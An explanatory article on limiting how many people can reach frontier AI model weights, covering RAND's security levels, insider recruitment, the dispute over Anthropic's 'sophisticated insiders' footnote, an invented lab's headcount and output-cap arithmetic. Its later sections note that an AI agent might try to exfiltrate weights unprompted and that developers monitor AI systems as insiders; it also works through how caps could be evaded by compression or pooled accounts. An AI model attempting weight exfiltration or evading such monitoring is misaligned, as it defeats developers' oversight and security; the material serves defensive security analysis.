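# Limiting the number of people with access to frontier model weights

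## What model weights are and who works with them

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns during training and then uses to turn an input into an output. In a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots and coding agents, they hold nearly everything the developer paid for in training. Developers store the weights as files. Limiting the number of people who can reach those files is one of several defences that security researchers have proposed for frontier models, meaning models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their day. Anyone who can open the files can probably copy them, or somebody else could use that person's access to reach them. It is harder to decide how far to limit access, because most of the people who have it need it for their work.

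### Weights, checkpoints and what a thief gains

Training changes the weights in many small steps over weeks or months. Along the way, the training software saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that engineers can resume after a hardware failure or compare different stages of the run. A checkpoint from late in the run may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model for a particular purpose, produces more files. The weights of one model therefore usually exist in several versions, and a rule that covers only the released version does not limit access to the others.

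*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organization RAND and the starting point for much of this debate, puts the weights of frontier models in the range of terabytes. Companies that keep their weights private rarely publish exact sizes, but open releases give an idea. *Kimi K3*, the description that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published with its model of the same name, lists 2.8 trillion parameters (learned numbers). Storing them takes about 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter, or 5.6 terabytes at sixteen. RAND considers this size helpful to defenders because such a large transfer over a network is easier to notice. It helps less against someone inside the building, since 1.4 terabytes fits on a drive the size of a matchbox.

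The files are worth stealing because a model costs far more to train than to run. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both old models by now, against less than half a cent to run a model for a thousand tokens. A thief would also need computing power for inference, which is the running of a trained model, and the architecture, which is the layout of the network into which the numbers fit. RAND thinks an attacker might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. The architecture is also harder to keep secret than the weights, because more people need to know it and an engineer can remember it.

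"Little more than computing power" needs a qualification. A server with eight 80-gigabyte accelerator chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, so holding a 1.4-terabyte model takes at least three such servers. That requirement would stop a hobbyist but not a well-funded criminal group or a state.

Once the thief has the model running, most of the developer's safeguards no longer work. Sella Nevo, who directed the RAND center behind the report, explained why in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris. The developer monitors use on its own servers, so it can't monitor a copy running elsewhere, and a thief can fine-tune away the refusals trained into the model. Rodriguez asked whether a stolen model loses its value when the next generation arrives. Nevo said that depends on the concern. In a race between countries, the advantage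 fades, though it may last years. If the concern is that somebody will use the model to do something terrible, the danger is no smaller because the company has a better model a few months later.

Kimi K3's weights are free to download, and Leung (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* that anyone can run a model of this kind on their own infrastructure. A thief could do the same with stolen weights. RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model after a public release, so limits on access concern only weights that a developer means to keep private. Those weights can still leak. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing press coverage of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

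A limit on the number of people with access to model weights is conceivable because a company can keep the weights on a few servers and guard those. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with research know-how, which spreads through code, documents and conversation and can't be locked in one place. Weights need guarding because, according to the paper, a stolen weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability", whereas a stolen idea helps only an organization that can build on it.

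### Where staff handle the weights

RAND divides the work into five environments, and the people in them need rather different things.

During training, model developers design and monitor the run, while infrastructure engineers maintain the chips, network and storage. The infrastructure engineers may well have broader access, because whoever administers a storage system can often read the data on it.

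The second environment is research on trained models. Some researchers fine-tune the model. Others do interpretability research, which tries to establish what goes on inside a network. Some interpretability researchers say they must be able to read large parts of the weights freely, though Nevo calls this contested. RAND notes that popular debugging and interpretability software gives its users full access to the weights, so a researcher can have that access just because they use the standard tools.

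Internal deployment means the company's use of its own model, for instance to write code. Most employees who use it only send prompts and read the replies, but the engineers who run the internal service have more access.

Customers use a publicly served model through an application programming interface (API). They send text and receive output, and some APIs also provide token probabilities or fine-tuning. Engineers load the weights onto the serving machines and tune the system for speed, and reliability engineers respond to failures, including at night. Customers expect the service to be available at all hours, which limits how far a company can isolate the machines.

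Finally, another organization can install the model on its own premises and run it independently. That organization's system administrators, whom the developer neither hired nor manages, may then be able to reach the files as well.

A list of job titles drawn from these five places would still miss some people. Experts told RAND that some staff, for example in operations or the legal department, may hold "break glass" access, meaning emergency or compliance permissions that can include every relevant encryption key. RAND is particularly worried about these permissions because they bypass most other defences and some of the departments that hold them know little about technology. Nevo said in 2024 that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the labs that took security most seriously. He thought this was far too many, but granted that model developers, infrastructure developers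 and interpretability researchers did in some sense need access to do their jobs.

### How a person's access becomes a route to theft

An insider is someone whose job gives them access that an outsider would have to break in to get. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes a definition of insider risk that covers people who use their access to do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". Unwitting harm matters at least as much as deliberate harm, though the word "insider" suggests a traitor.

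Some insiders act on their own, out of grievance or conviction, while others are recruited. According to Nevo, a competent intelligence service usually finds out what an employee already believes and builds a story around it, rather than openly offering millions for a betrayal. An engineer who thinks AI should belong to everyone might meet an organization that claims to be working for that goal, and one who thinks the company is too secretive might meet someone posing as a sympathetic journalist. The recruiter never has to reveal who is really asking, which lowers both the recruiter's risk and the employee's resistance. Sometimes no story is needed. Ana Montes, a US intelligence analyst, passed information to Cuba from 1985 to 2001 because she opposed US policy in Central America.

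Money also works, as do threats against the employee or the employee's family. These methods overlap. Nevo describes a recruiter who starts with favours too small for anyone to mind, then uses the record of them as blackmail once the employee begins to refuse.

A patient adversary can instead get its own agent hired. Soviet intelligence recruited Kim Philby while he was a student at Cambridge and steered him into the most sensitive parts of the British government. RAND observes that employers in a field tend to screen for similar things, so a state can prepare agents long before it chooses a company to target. Nobody seems to know how common this is. Nevo said so too, and called it one of the most extreme methods.

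Employees can also cause a breach without meaning any harm. People leave copies of sensitive data on poorly protected servers or accidentally publish passwords in public code, and Toyota and Microsoft have both had breaches of this kind. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to such mistakes. Outsiders can also steal an employee's credentials, the passwords and keys that prove identity to a computer system, and use them to log in as that employee. Careful vetting would not have prevented the breach of the password manager LastPass, in which attackers got in through outdated media software on an employee's personal computer, recorded the keystrokes, and used the captured password to reach the company's sensitive material.

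RAND's cases of recruitment and placement come mostly from governments and armed forces. One comes from a telephone maker, and none from an AI developer. The experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but they differed widely on how feasible the human-intelligence methods are. The evidence on stolen credentials is much stronger and includes a long record of ordinary corporate breaches.

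### Rules for granting access

Least privilege is a standard way for security teams to limit what any one person's access allows. Each person gets only the permissions their job requires, and loses them when the job no longer requires them. A researcher who only needs the model's answers would be able to query the model but not access the weight files.

Standing access lasts until somebody revokes it, while time-limited access expires after a set task or period. A password stolen from someone whose access has expired doesn't give the thief access to the weights. Standing permissions accumulate as people change teams and nobody remembers to revoke them.

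Multi-party authorization requires at least two people to approve an action. Its opposite is unilateral access, which one person can use alone. RAND proposes applying the rule to changes in security-relevant code, and stresses that there should be no "force submit" button or other bypass. For deliberate copies of the full weights, such as to a new data center, RAND proposes that several people approve each copy, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. An adversary would then have to corrupt or deceive more than one person.

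None of this limits access to a specific number of people. If three hundred people need the files to do their jobs, least privilege allows all three hundred to have them.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND ties its recommendations to five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and defines each by the attacker it should stop. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also has every protection from SL1 and SL2. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions, along with the rough size of operation RAND assumed for each attacker.

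| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access |
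| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND describes a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that can "likely thwart" its attackers. The wording for SL5 is weaker, requiring only a plausible claim that the system can do so, and in 2024 RAND judged that level out of reach. RAND presents the measures listed under each level as a way to calibrate and declines to call them a standard.

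The most important step for access is from SL2 to SL3. RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for SL2, though it warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL2 therefore allows broad access, limited to relevant employees but including the full development team. SL3 adds insiders to the threat model, in the same class as criminal syndicates because RAND thinks a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. At this level, RAND treats reducing the number of people with authorized access as a critical measure and sets numerical limits. The reduction also helps protect against outsiders, since it leaves fewer employees for them to impersonate.

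A company can accept the need to limit access to model weights and still not know how small the group has to be. RAND questioned 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and they could not agree on whether the number of people authorized to access the weights must fall to the low tens.

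## Who counts as having access, and how to count them

A limit in the low tens means little without a definition of access. Nevo's estimate that hundreds of people had access at the most careful labs has the same problem. It might include both engineers who can copy the files onto a drive and researchers who can run experiments on the weights but can't remove them. A company that reports 30 people may be stricter than one that reports 300, or it may define access differently.

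### Six kinds of access

Nearly all employees of a frontier developer can query its models, and so can its customers. People with only this access may get past the safeguards and misuse the model, and with enough replies they could train another model to imitate it, but they won't have the weights. A count that measures exposure to weight theft therefore shouldn't include them.

Researchers can even fine-tune a model through a restricted interface, which is software that lets people use or train a model without letting them read out its weights. The researcher uploads training examples and chooses some settings, the system trains the model and stores the new weights, and the researcher gets back only the name of a model to query. Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) lists an October 2024 plan to give researchers good tools "without direct access to model weights".

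One researcher with such a tool could still train away a model's refusals and use the altered model on the company's machines. This may be as dangerous as theft. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, recommends that developers of very advanced models account for unauthorized modification and internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product. A count of people who could misuse models inside the company would include these researchers.

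Some research needs code that the designers of an interface did not foresee. A developer can let researchers run any code they like on the machines that hold the weights, and put an output cap on those machines to limit how fast data can leave. The code can read every weight, so only the cap stops a researcher from copying out the whole model, and whether these researchers count as having access depends on how far one trusts the cap. At one gigabyte a day, copying out a 1.4-terabyte model would take 1,400 days, or almost four years, though compressing the weights first would shorten that. A researcher could copy out something smaller, such as a description of the architecture, in minutes.

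Direct read access is the ability to open, and therefore copy, the weight files. How easily people with the same permissions could remove the weights depends on the machine. One person could send the files out with a single command from a machine with an ordinary internet connection, but on an isolated machine they would still have to find a way to get the data off it.

Permission to copy weights is only a little stronger than permission to read them, because any program that can read a file can also write its contents elsewhere. But staff who copy weights to new data centers use channels built for large transfers, where moving a terabyte looks routine. They can also create a second set of files, perhaps with looser read permissions than the first.

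Somebody who can change the code or the permissions that guard the weights can have the strongest kind of access without permission to read anything. They can add themselves to the list of readers, raise the output cap, or alter the serving software so that it sends the weights elsewhere, and they can do any of this for an accomplice.

The risk of theft depends on whether a person can get the weights alone. It is therefore useful to count everyone with unilateral access, whatever kind of permission they hold. An engineer who can read the files only after a colleague approves each session does not have unilateral access. An administrator who has no permission to read the files but has sole control of the access list does have it, because they can add themselves to the list.

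### People who are hard to classify

Among the hard cases, administrators who can grant themselves access are the easiest to classify. They belong in the unilateral count even if they aren't on any access list for the weights, because they can add themselves. The grant leaves a record and may trigger an alert within seconds, but the alert only helps if colleagues can react before the data leaves. An administrator should be excluded from the unilateral count only if the system refuses the grant until a second person approves it, and the administrator can't remove that requirement alone.

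The "break glass" emergency permissions that experts described to RAND raise a similar problem, except that the holders already have the grant. They may not have used it for years, so a count based on access logs would miss them. A company can split an emergency key so that two people must combine their parts, but anyone who can use the key alone has unilateral access.

It seems fair to count people who can request access as having joint access, even if they have never requested it, and to move them to the unilateral column if approval is automatic or if they can approve their own requests. Plans that Anthropic published in October 2024 would replace persistent, high-privilege access to weights with temporary grants. To get one, an employee would have to respond to a prompt on a hardware device, give a justification and get another employee's approval. The number of people with standing access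 can then fall close to zero while the group that can obtain the weights stays as large as before. This is still an improvement, since a thief who takes over an engineer's account has to make a request in that engineer's name and get someone to approve it. How much it helps depends on the approver, and a teammate who accepts all twenty requests they receive each day adds little protection.

Executives have a form of access that permission systems don't record. A chief executive probably can't open the weight files and may not know where they are, but can order someone who can open them to do so. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends controls on the ability of staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get around a company's internal usage rules. That recommendation covers misuse of the model, not the number of people who can read its files. For a headcount, the executive has joint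 access, because an administrator has to cooperate. But an executive's order is harder to refuse than a colleague's request, so the need for a second person offers less protection here than in other cases of joint access.

Software also has access to the weights. A serving system reads them through a service account (an account that belongs to a program) whenever a new machine starts up. Anyone who can instruct or alter the program can use its permissions, so the count should include them.

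AI agents make it harder to count who has access because they take instructions in ordinary language and can carry out long tasks. An agent may use one engineer's credentials or a team's shared account. If it can read the weights and 40 people can give it tasks, all 40 have a possible route to the weights, although the agent might refuse or a monitor might catch the attempt.

An AI agent could also try to take the weights without any human asking. Anthropic now treats AI systems as insiders. It plans to log all critical development work and search the logs for "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists model weight security among the measures to block harmful actions by the company's own models.

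Listing agents separately, with the accounts they use, what those accounts can read and who can direct them, is more informative than adding them to the headcount. A developer might start a thousand copies in the morning and stop them by evening, and the copies are likely to share the same faults because they all run on the same weights.

Cloud providers' staff are the most disputed case. Frontier developers rent much of their computing power, so other companies' employees replace failed parts and run the software that divides machines among customers. The developer may not know how many of these employees there are.

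### The dispute over Anthropic's "sophisticated insiders"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Under version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025, the third level (ASL-3) required the company to be "highly protected" against most attackers trying to steal model weights. These included criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. The requirement excluded state programs that target the company specifically and about ten other organizations with state-level resources.

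Version 2.2 also excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated ones. Previously, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A footnote classed insiders as sophisticated if they had standing access to "systems that process model weights" or could ask for temporary access. Anyone else was a basic insider. "Sophisticated" is an odd word for this because the definition depends on access rather than skill, so a careless new engineer with a login to a serving machine would count as sophisticated.

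Anthropic called the revision minor. Nine days later, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that outsiders could not tell how many employees it covered (*Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, 2025). He guessed that the phrase covered everyone who could work with the weights other than through a trusted, restricted interface, which could be a high fraction of the technical staff. In that case, he doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected even against organized criminals, who typically hack an insider and use that person's access. He also suspected that Anthropic was not meeting the old standard when it made the change, though he listed ways it might have been.

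The guess about the fraction is based only on the wording. The argument about criminals is stronger, because even if a company declares a dishonest engineer out of scope, a criminal group that has stolen that engineer's password is still in scope and can do most of the same things.

According to Greenblatt, Anthropic justified the change by saying that theft contributed little to the risks ASL-3 addresses, such as amateurs getting help with biological weapons. Greenblatt replied that others might steal a valuable model for their own reasons and that it could then spread widely.

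In November 2025, Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, extended the argument to people outside Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run Anthropic's model, Claude, in their data centers. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies gave the order, its espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to a machine holding the weights, and could alter the access logs and extract the weights without too much difficulty. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams. It had excluded some insiders from this promise, but Habryka took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic, or at most its contractors.

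Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely, giving about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. The entrepreneur Max Hodak, arguing with him on Twitter, put the chance that Microsoft had a team attacking its own American customers at roughly zero. Still, Habryka objected that Anthropic had made a promise about classes of attacker, whatever their motives, and probably wasn't keeping it.

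Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post that the company applies its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys models and had made no exceptions for cloud partners. Habryka reported that Clinton later said briefly that the May revision addressed the concern.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said explicitly that the revision put the scenario out of scope. He understood "insider" to cover people with authorized access even if another company employs them, and he cited a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in support. He considered this a natural category because such people are hard to defend against for similar reasons wherever they work, and because the company has its own motives for keeping the group contained and vetted. He added that at this level of AI capability he worried mainly about individual terrorists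 and small groups, so he thought it enough to keep out most opportunistic attackers.

Habryka had asked between five and fifteen people and had met nobody outside Anthropic who found this reading natural. By his estimate, it would make 2,000 to 3,000 people sophisticated insiders, where he and the others had assumed 50 to 100. Both figures are guesses and neither comes from Anthropic, but they differ by a factor of at least 20, entirely because of how one reads a footnote. RAND's report doesn't settle the matter. Another participant searched it for "insider" and found that it almost always mentions only employees, but that one passage gives employees as just an example.

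Karnofsky didn't believe that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access to the weights, and he expected more people to have it inside Anthropic than at the partners. Habryka answered that the footnote refers to access to systems that process the weights, not authorized access to the weights themselves, and that an executive at a data-center company can more or less walk up to one of those systems. Karnofsky then acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorized access. Even after asking around, he wasn't sure why the footnote used a different phrase.

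If sophisticated insiders need authorized access to the weights, then a cloud technician without it isn't one, and Anthropic's promise of protection covers theft by that technician. Karnofsky accepted this. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against partner employees who could touch the machines but had no authorized access, though he said that the judgment wasn't his to make and that he didn't know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought such strong protection was unlikely. He believed that hundreds of people had both the opportunity and the motive to get at the weights, then added that it might only be tens.

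The thread contains some evidence on both sides of whether cloud staff can take the weights. One commenter described Amazon's Nitro System, which Amazon designed so that none of its personnel, however privileged, can reach customers' data. The security firm NCC Group examined the system and found no gaps that would compromise this claim. Habryka argued that it is extremely difficult to protect a machine's memory from someone with unlimited physical access to it. He noted that Anthropic had written a paper on what such protection would take, and that most of those measures were not standard practice in data centers. The Nitro review is good evidence that an Amazon administrator can't simply log in and read the weights, but it doesn't cover Google or Microsoft. The attackers Habryka has in mind would also be harder to defend against, because they would be working on the hardware with their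 employer's help.

Habryka wanted Anthropic to write an exemption for compute providers into the policy, stop using the word "insider", or at least define it. Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification, but that the episode had made him doubt the value of such detailed rules.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 as version 3.0, which is less detailed. Anthropic explained that it had found specific lists of controls too rigid for future models and preferred to ask what argument a developer should be able to make about risk. The main text of version 3.0 refers to insiders but doesn't divide them into basic and sophisticated or specify whether they include a cloud partner's staff. Anthropic's summaries of later versions, up to version 3.3 of May 26, 2026, mention no change on this point. The company still commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, but it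 is unclear whether the 2025 exclusion still describes what those protections cover.

For models that could dramatically accelerate AI research, version 3.0 is much more demanding than the old footnote. Anthropic recommends that all developers in the industry be able to argue that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe, but says it can't commit to following this recommendation on its own. The same passage is relevant to cloud partners that are also competitors, such as Google. Anthropic writes that companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights.

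### Counting the people at an invented laboratory

Quillon is an imaginary developer with 1,400 employees and one frontier model whose weights it keeps private. A regulator asks how many people have access to the weights. Quillon checks the access list for the released model's files, finds 24 names, and correctly reports 24.

The list records named permissions, which are those explicitly granted to a person. Effective permissions also include everything a person could get by using the permissions they already have. These take longer to work out because the routes to access run through several systems and teams, and even the US National Security Agency has failed to count its privileged users. At Quillon, 9 administrators can add themselves to the list, 7 people hold emergency access, 12 engineers can change the software that protects the files without review, and another 11 engineers have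 temporary access on the day of the count. They bring the total to 63 people who could each copy the released model without help. Another 40 can give tasks to an AI agent whose account can read the files.

Some people can access only other versions of the model. Quillon's researchers compare checkpoints, and 85 of them can open one from the last week of training but not the released version. A checkpoint that late would be almost as useful to a thief, so the table adds these people before widening the definition further. It counts each person once, in the first row that applies.

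| Whom the count includes (invented figures) | People added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Employees named on the access list for the released model | 24 | 24 |
| Administrators, emergency holders and engineers who can get around the list alone | 28 | 52 |
| Engineers with a temporary grant today | 11 | 63 |
| Staff who can direct an AI agent that can read the files | 40 | 103 |
| Researchers who can read a late checkpoint | 85 | 188 |
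| Engineers who could request a temporary grant with a colleague's approval | 119 | 307 |
| Researchers who can run their own code on the weights under an output cap | 125 | 432 |
| Cloud provider's staff who can log in to the host machines | 60 | 492 |
| Cloud provider's technicians who can touch the machines | 240 | 732 |

Quillon's count of sophisticated insiders depends on how the disputed footnote is read. If it means people with authorized access to the weights, as Karnofsky had assumed, Quillon has 161: the 24 on the list, the 7 with emergency access, and the 130 who hold a temporary grant or could request one. If it means people with access to systems that process the weights, the number could be as high as 432 among Quillon's own employees, or 732 including everyone at the cloud provider who can log in to the machines or touch them.

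These figures describe a single day. Over a year, 41 different people appear on Quillon's access list, because some change jobs and others replace them. Another 35 hold a role that can bypass the list, and 96 use a temporary grant at least once. Assuming no overlap, 172 people could have copied the released model without help at some point in the year, compared with 63 today. Today's figure is the relevant one for the risk that a thief steals a password tonight, but the annual figure is better for the risk from employees, since a person who had access for one week in March could have made a copy then.

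Quillon could also count accounts instead of people. Its 24 listed employees have 31 accounts, because some use a separate one for administration, and 18 programs have accounts that can read the files, for a total of 49. But the 7 people with emergency access share one login, so this method counts them as one. Counting accounts is sensible for assessing the risk of stolen passwords, provided that nobody shares an account. Recruiters and blackmailers target people, so assessing those risks requires counting people.

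Now suppose Quillon requires a second person's approval for everything the 63 can currently do alone, and closes off every way around the rule. The number with unilateral access to the released model through their own permissions falls to zero, although nobody has lost their job or been moved off the project. If any of the *n* people can approve any other, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs could copy the weights together, which is 1,953 pairs for 63 people. If approval must come from a separate security team of 8, there are 63 × 8, or 504, such pairs. These counts show that a two-person rule can be tighter or looser depending on who may approve, but they don't measure risk, because corrupting two people is much harder than corrupting one. Quillon could now truthfully announce that none of these people can copy the released model alone, although the 85 researchers could still open their checkpoint.

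Before that change, the most useful single figure for assessing the risk of theft by one person would have been 188, the number of people at Quillon who could, on the day of the count, reach a readable copy of the model or a near-equivalent without a colleague's approval. This excludes the researchers under the output cap. To produce the figure, Quillon would have to trace permissions through its storage, deployment software and agents' accounts, then remove duplicates. The figure of 24 comes from a single list, so a regulator who doesn't specify what to count will probably get that one.

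## RAND's limits of 100, 50 and 20 people

RAND's 2024 report sets a separate limit for each kind of access. At SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, the report allows 100 people to run their own code on the weights under an output cap, 50 people to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 people to make copies. It sets no numerical limits below SL3 and does not lower them at higher levels.

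### From "relevant subgroups" to a number

At SL1, a company gives only "relevant subgroups" of employees access to its weights and logs which accounts access them. RAND bases permissions at this level on a few broad roles, such as engineering, human resources and IT, so the subgroups can be large.

SL2 restricts how people access the weights more than how many people have access. The company keeps the weights on servers, never on laptops. Staff connect through the internal network and confirm their identity with a hardware key, either for every action or after a short interval such as 60 seconds. But the full relevant development team still has access, and a researcher may copy the weights to another server for an experiment if the copy gets the same protection.

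The three limits apply at SL3, where the company also keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places and employees can no longer make extra copies for convenience. Only people with a concrete need get the more flexible kinds of access, so a company where 30 people have that need shouldn't give access to more just because the limit allows it. People who only send prompts to the model don't count toward the limits.

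RAND doesn't specify whether the three groups overlap. The total limit is 100 people if the 20 who can make copies are among the 50 and the 50 are among the 100, but 170 if the groups are separate. It is also unclear whether the limits apply to each frontier model separately or to all of a company's frontier models together.

Quillon, the imaginary developer from the previous section, would fail this benchmark, even though its headline figure of 24 is well under 50. Those 24 employees can copy the files without help, but SL3 allows direct access only in isolation, so Quillon would break the rule with even one such employee. It also has 125 researchers who run their own code under an output cap, 25 more than the limit of 100.

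### The rules that go with the limits

RAND adds several rules that matter as much as the numbers. Nobody may have persistent access, so the limit of 100 applies at any one time rather than over a year. No third-party service may have access to the weights.

The two-person rule for sensitive code covers the software that controls staff access to the weights. Security staff must also review any sensitive action before it takes effect, and RAND accepts that this may cause significant delay.

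The company runs background checks on all employees, and every six months it extensively screens those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. It also monitors what they do. Software looks for anomalies such as a jump in data leaving a machine, and security staff read a sample of the traffic. RAND sets the minimum size of the team that does all this at 24 people or 5% of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. At a company of 1,400, that is 70 people, more than RAND would allow to work with the weights directly.

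### Three ways to work with the weights

At SL3, even authorized staff may access the weights only through an interface that makes the weights hard to copy. RAND describes three such interfaces, but security teams may reject them or add others. A company can use different interfaces for different groups, as long as every copy of the weights is protected by at least one.

Alternative A is a set of functions that the security team has reviewed and certified as hard to abuse. For a public chatbot, the function accepts text and returns the model's next token, or the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. Researchers who fine-tune a model need more, so RAND proposes two further functions for them:

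1. The researcher's program sends in embedding vectors, which are the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. The server runs them through the network and returns the results from the final layer.
2. The program works out how those results ought to change and sends this back in the form of gradients. The server carries the calculation backwards through the network and returns gradients for the original inputs.

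RAND would open these two functions only to trusted researchers, but sets no limit on their number.

Certifying a function takes more than checking that it doesn't copy the weight files. If a function returns one weight at a time, a script can call it repeatedly until it has them all. RAND also warns against letting people run the model with any loss function they like. A loss function is the code that scores a model's output during training, and an engineer could write one whose score reveals part of the weights.

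Alternative B lets researchers run arbitrary code but caps the output. In RAND's example, one connection only carries code and data into the server, and another only carries results out, at no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. The limit of 100 people applies to this interface.

Alternative C, which RAND limits to 50 people, lets engineers run anything and see as much output as they like, but only on a computer or network with no outside connection. The company disables USB, Bluetooth and every other port, and guards keep storage devices from entering or leaving the room. Engineers can still leave with whatever they remember or have written on paper, which RAND assumes is very little. RAND calls this a promising approach for the most flexible work but expects it to cost more and be harder to scale. It also expects searches to become less reliable as digital devices get harder to spot.

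RAND doesn't explain why it allows 100 people to work under the output cap and only 50 on the isolated network, but the difference makes sense. Whatever code they run, a dishonest researcher under an output cap can take only what the cap lets through. On the isolated network, a single undetected storage device could hold the whole model. The 20 people who can make copies handle complete sets of weights as part of their job, which is presumably why their limit is the lowest.

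Many companies would have to change their tools first, since popular debugging and interpretability software satisfies none of the three alternatives.

### How long a theft would take under the output cap

Besides the server limited to 400 kilobytes an hour, RAND suggests limiting each approved researcher to 1 gigabyte of output a month. It reasons that some frontier models take up a terabyte or more, so stealing one would take too long to be worthwhile, even if a thief used the whole quota for it.

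This is clearly right for one person. A terabyte is 1,000 gigabytes, so it would take 1,000 months, or about 83 years. But the quota is per person, so 10 people working together would need a little over eight years, and 100 people would need 10 months.

These times apply only if a thief needs the entire file, and RAND advises against assuming this for two reasons. First, models often store each weight in 16 bits, but a copy with 4 bits per weight is a quarter of the size and can still perform well. Second, many models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network, so a thief might get dangerous capabilities from perhaps a quarter of the weights. RAND therefore recommends treating the effective size as at least ten times smaller than the size in memory, and preferably smaller still. With a tenfold reduction, one person would need about eight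 years and 100 people would need about a month.

Even tenfold may be too little. A thief who could use both shortcuts on a one-terabyte model stored at 16 bits would need only a sixteenth of the file, or 62.5 gigabytes. One hundred people could take that out in 19 days.

In the same passage, RAND also gives a much stricter example in which everyone's total output stays below 1% of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 10 gigabytes a year. A single researcher with a quota of 1 gigabyte a month could exceed that limit by taking out 12 gigabytes in a year.

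| RAND's example, applied to a one-terabyte model | Share of the file that can leave in a year | Time to take the whole file | Time if the effective size is ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB a month, one person | 1.2% | 83 years | 8.3 years |
| 1 GB a month each, 50 accounts | 60% | 20 months | 2 months |
| 1 GB a month each, 100 people | 120% | 10 months | 1 month |
| One server sending 400 KB an hour | 0.35% | 285 years | 29 years |
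| Total output of 1% a year | 1% | 100 years | 10 years |

The table has a row for 50 accounts because RAND recommends a hard limit on how many accounts receive a quota and suggests 50 as an example. A few paragraphs later, it allows 100 people to have this kind of access. A company could follow both limits if only half of the 100 people had a quota at any time, but RAND doesn't propose this and may not have reconciled the two figures.

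A company that can enforce the total cap has less reason to worry about exactly how many people have access than one that relies on a personal quota. Under a personal quota, each additional researcher adds another gigabyte a month to what a group of thieves could take. Under the total cap, an additional researcher means one more password that someone might steal, but doesn't increase the amount thieves could take, so they would still have to wait ten years or more.

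Whether researchers could work under such a cap depends on what they need to take out. RAND estimates that a person can read at most about 100 bits per second. Reading at that speed day and night for a month would take 32 megabytes, about a thirtieth of the quota. A company whose researchers only read results on a screen could set the quota far lower than 1 gigabyte. But researchers who want to analyse large amounts of the model's internal data on another machine would quickly use up a gigabyte.

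RAND says that rate limits may stop being workable if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities. One researcher could copy out a 20-gigabyte model in 20 months without exceeding their quota, or sooner if the model's effective size is smaller.

### Why SL4 and SL5 have no smaller number

The SL3 limits still apply at SL4 and SL5 because the levels are cumulative. RAND doesn't lower them at those levels, but it changes what the people within them can do.

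At SL4, RAND no longer relies on software to enforce the output cap. The company has to limit the rate physically, for example with cables that can't carry data any faster. The cap covers every continuous connection out of the protected setup that holds the weights. RAND suggests limiting total output to 5% of the size of the weights per year, but says this threshold needs more research. The SL3 limit was lower, at 1%, but applied only to researchers running their own code.

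For a one-terabyte model, an output limit of 5% a year is about 1,600 bytes, or 260 English words, a second. That is plenty for a research group, but a data center that serves a popular chatbot sends out far more. RAND allows several protected setups, each with its own copy of the weights. If each setup has its own 5% limit, the company can serve more customers, but a thief who controlled 20 setups could take a different twentieth of the model from each and have the whole model within a year.

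All connections to the setup also pass through specialized hardware that can't run arbitrary code and accepts only simple requests, such as for the model's output. Where the technology is available, the company uses confidential computing, in which a sealed part of the chip decrypts the weights and runs only code that auditors have approved. That code can return the model's reply but not the weights or their encryption key. Guards and digital systems prevent any one or two people from physically reaching the setup without further approval. A change to the interface software has to wait, for example for 24 hours, so that someone who takes over several employees' computers can't propose and approve it overnight.

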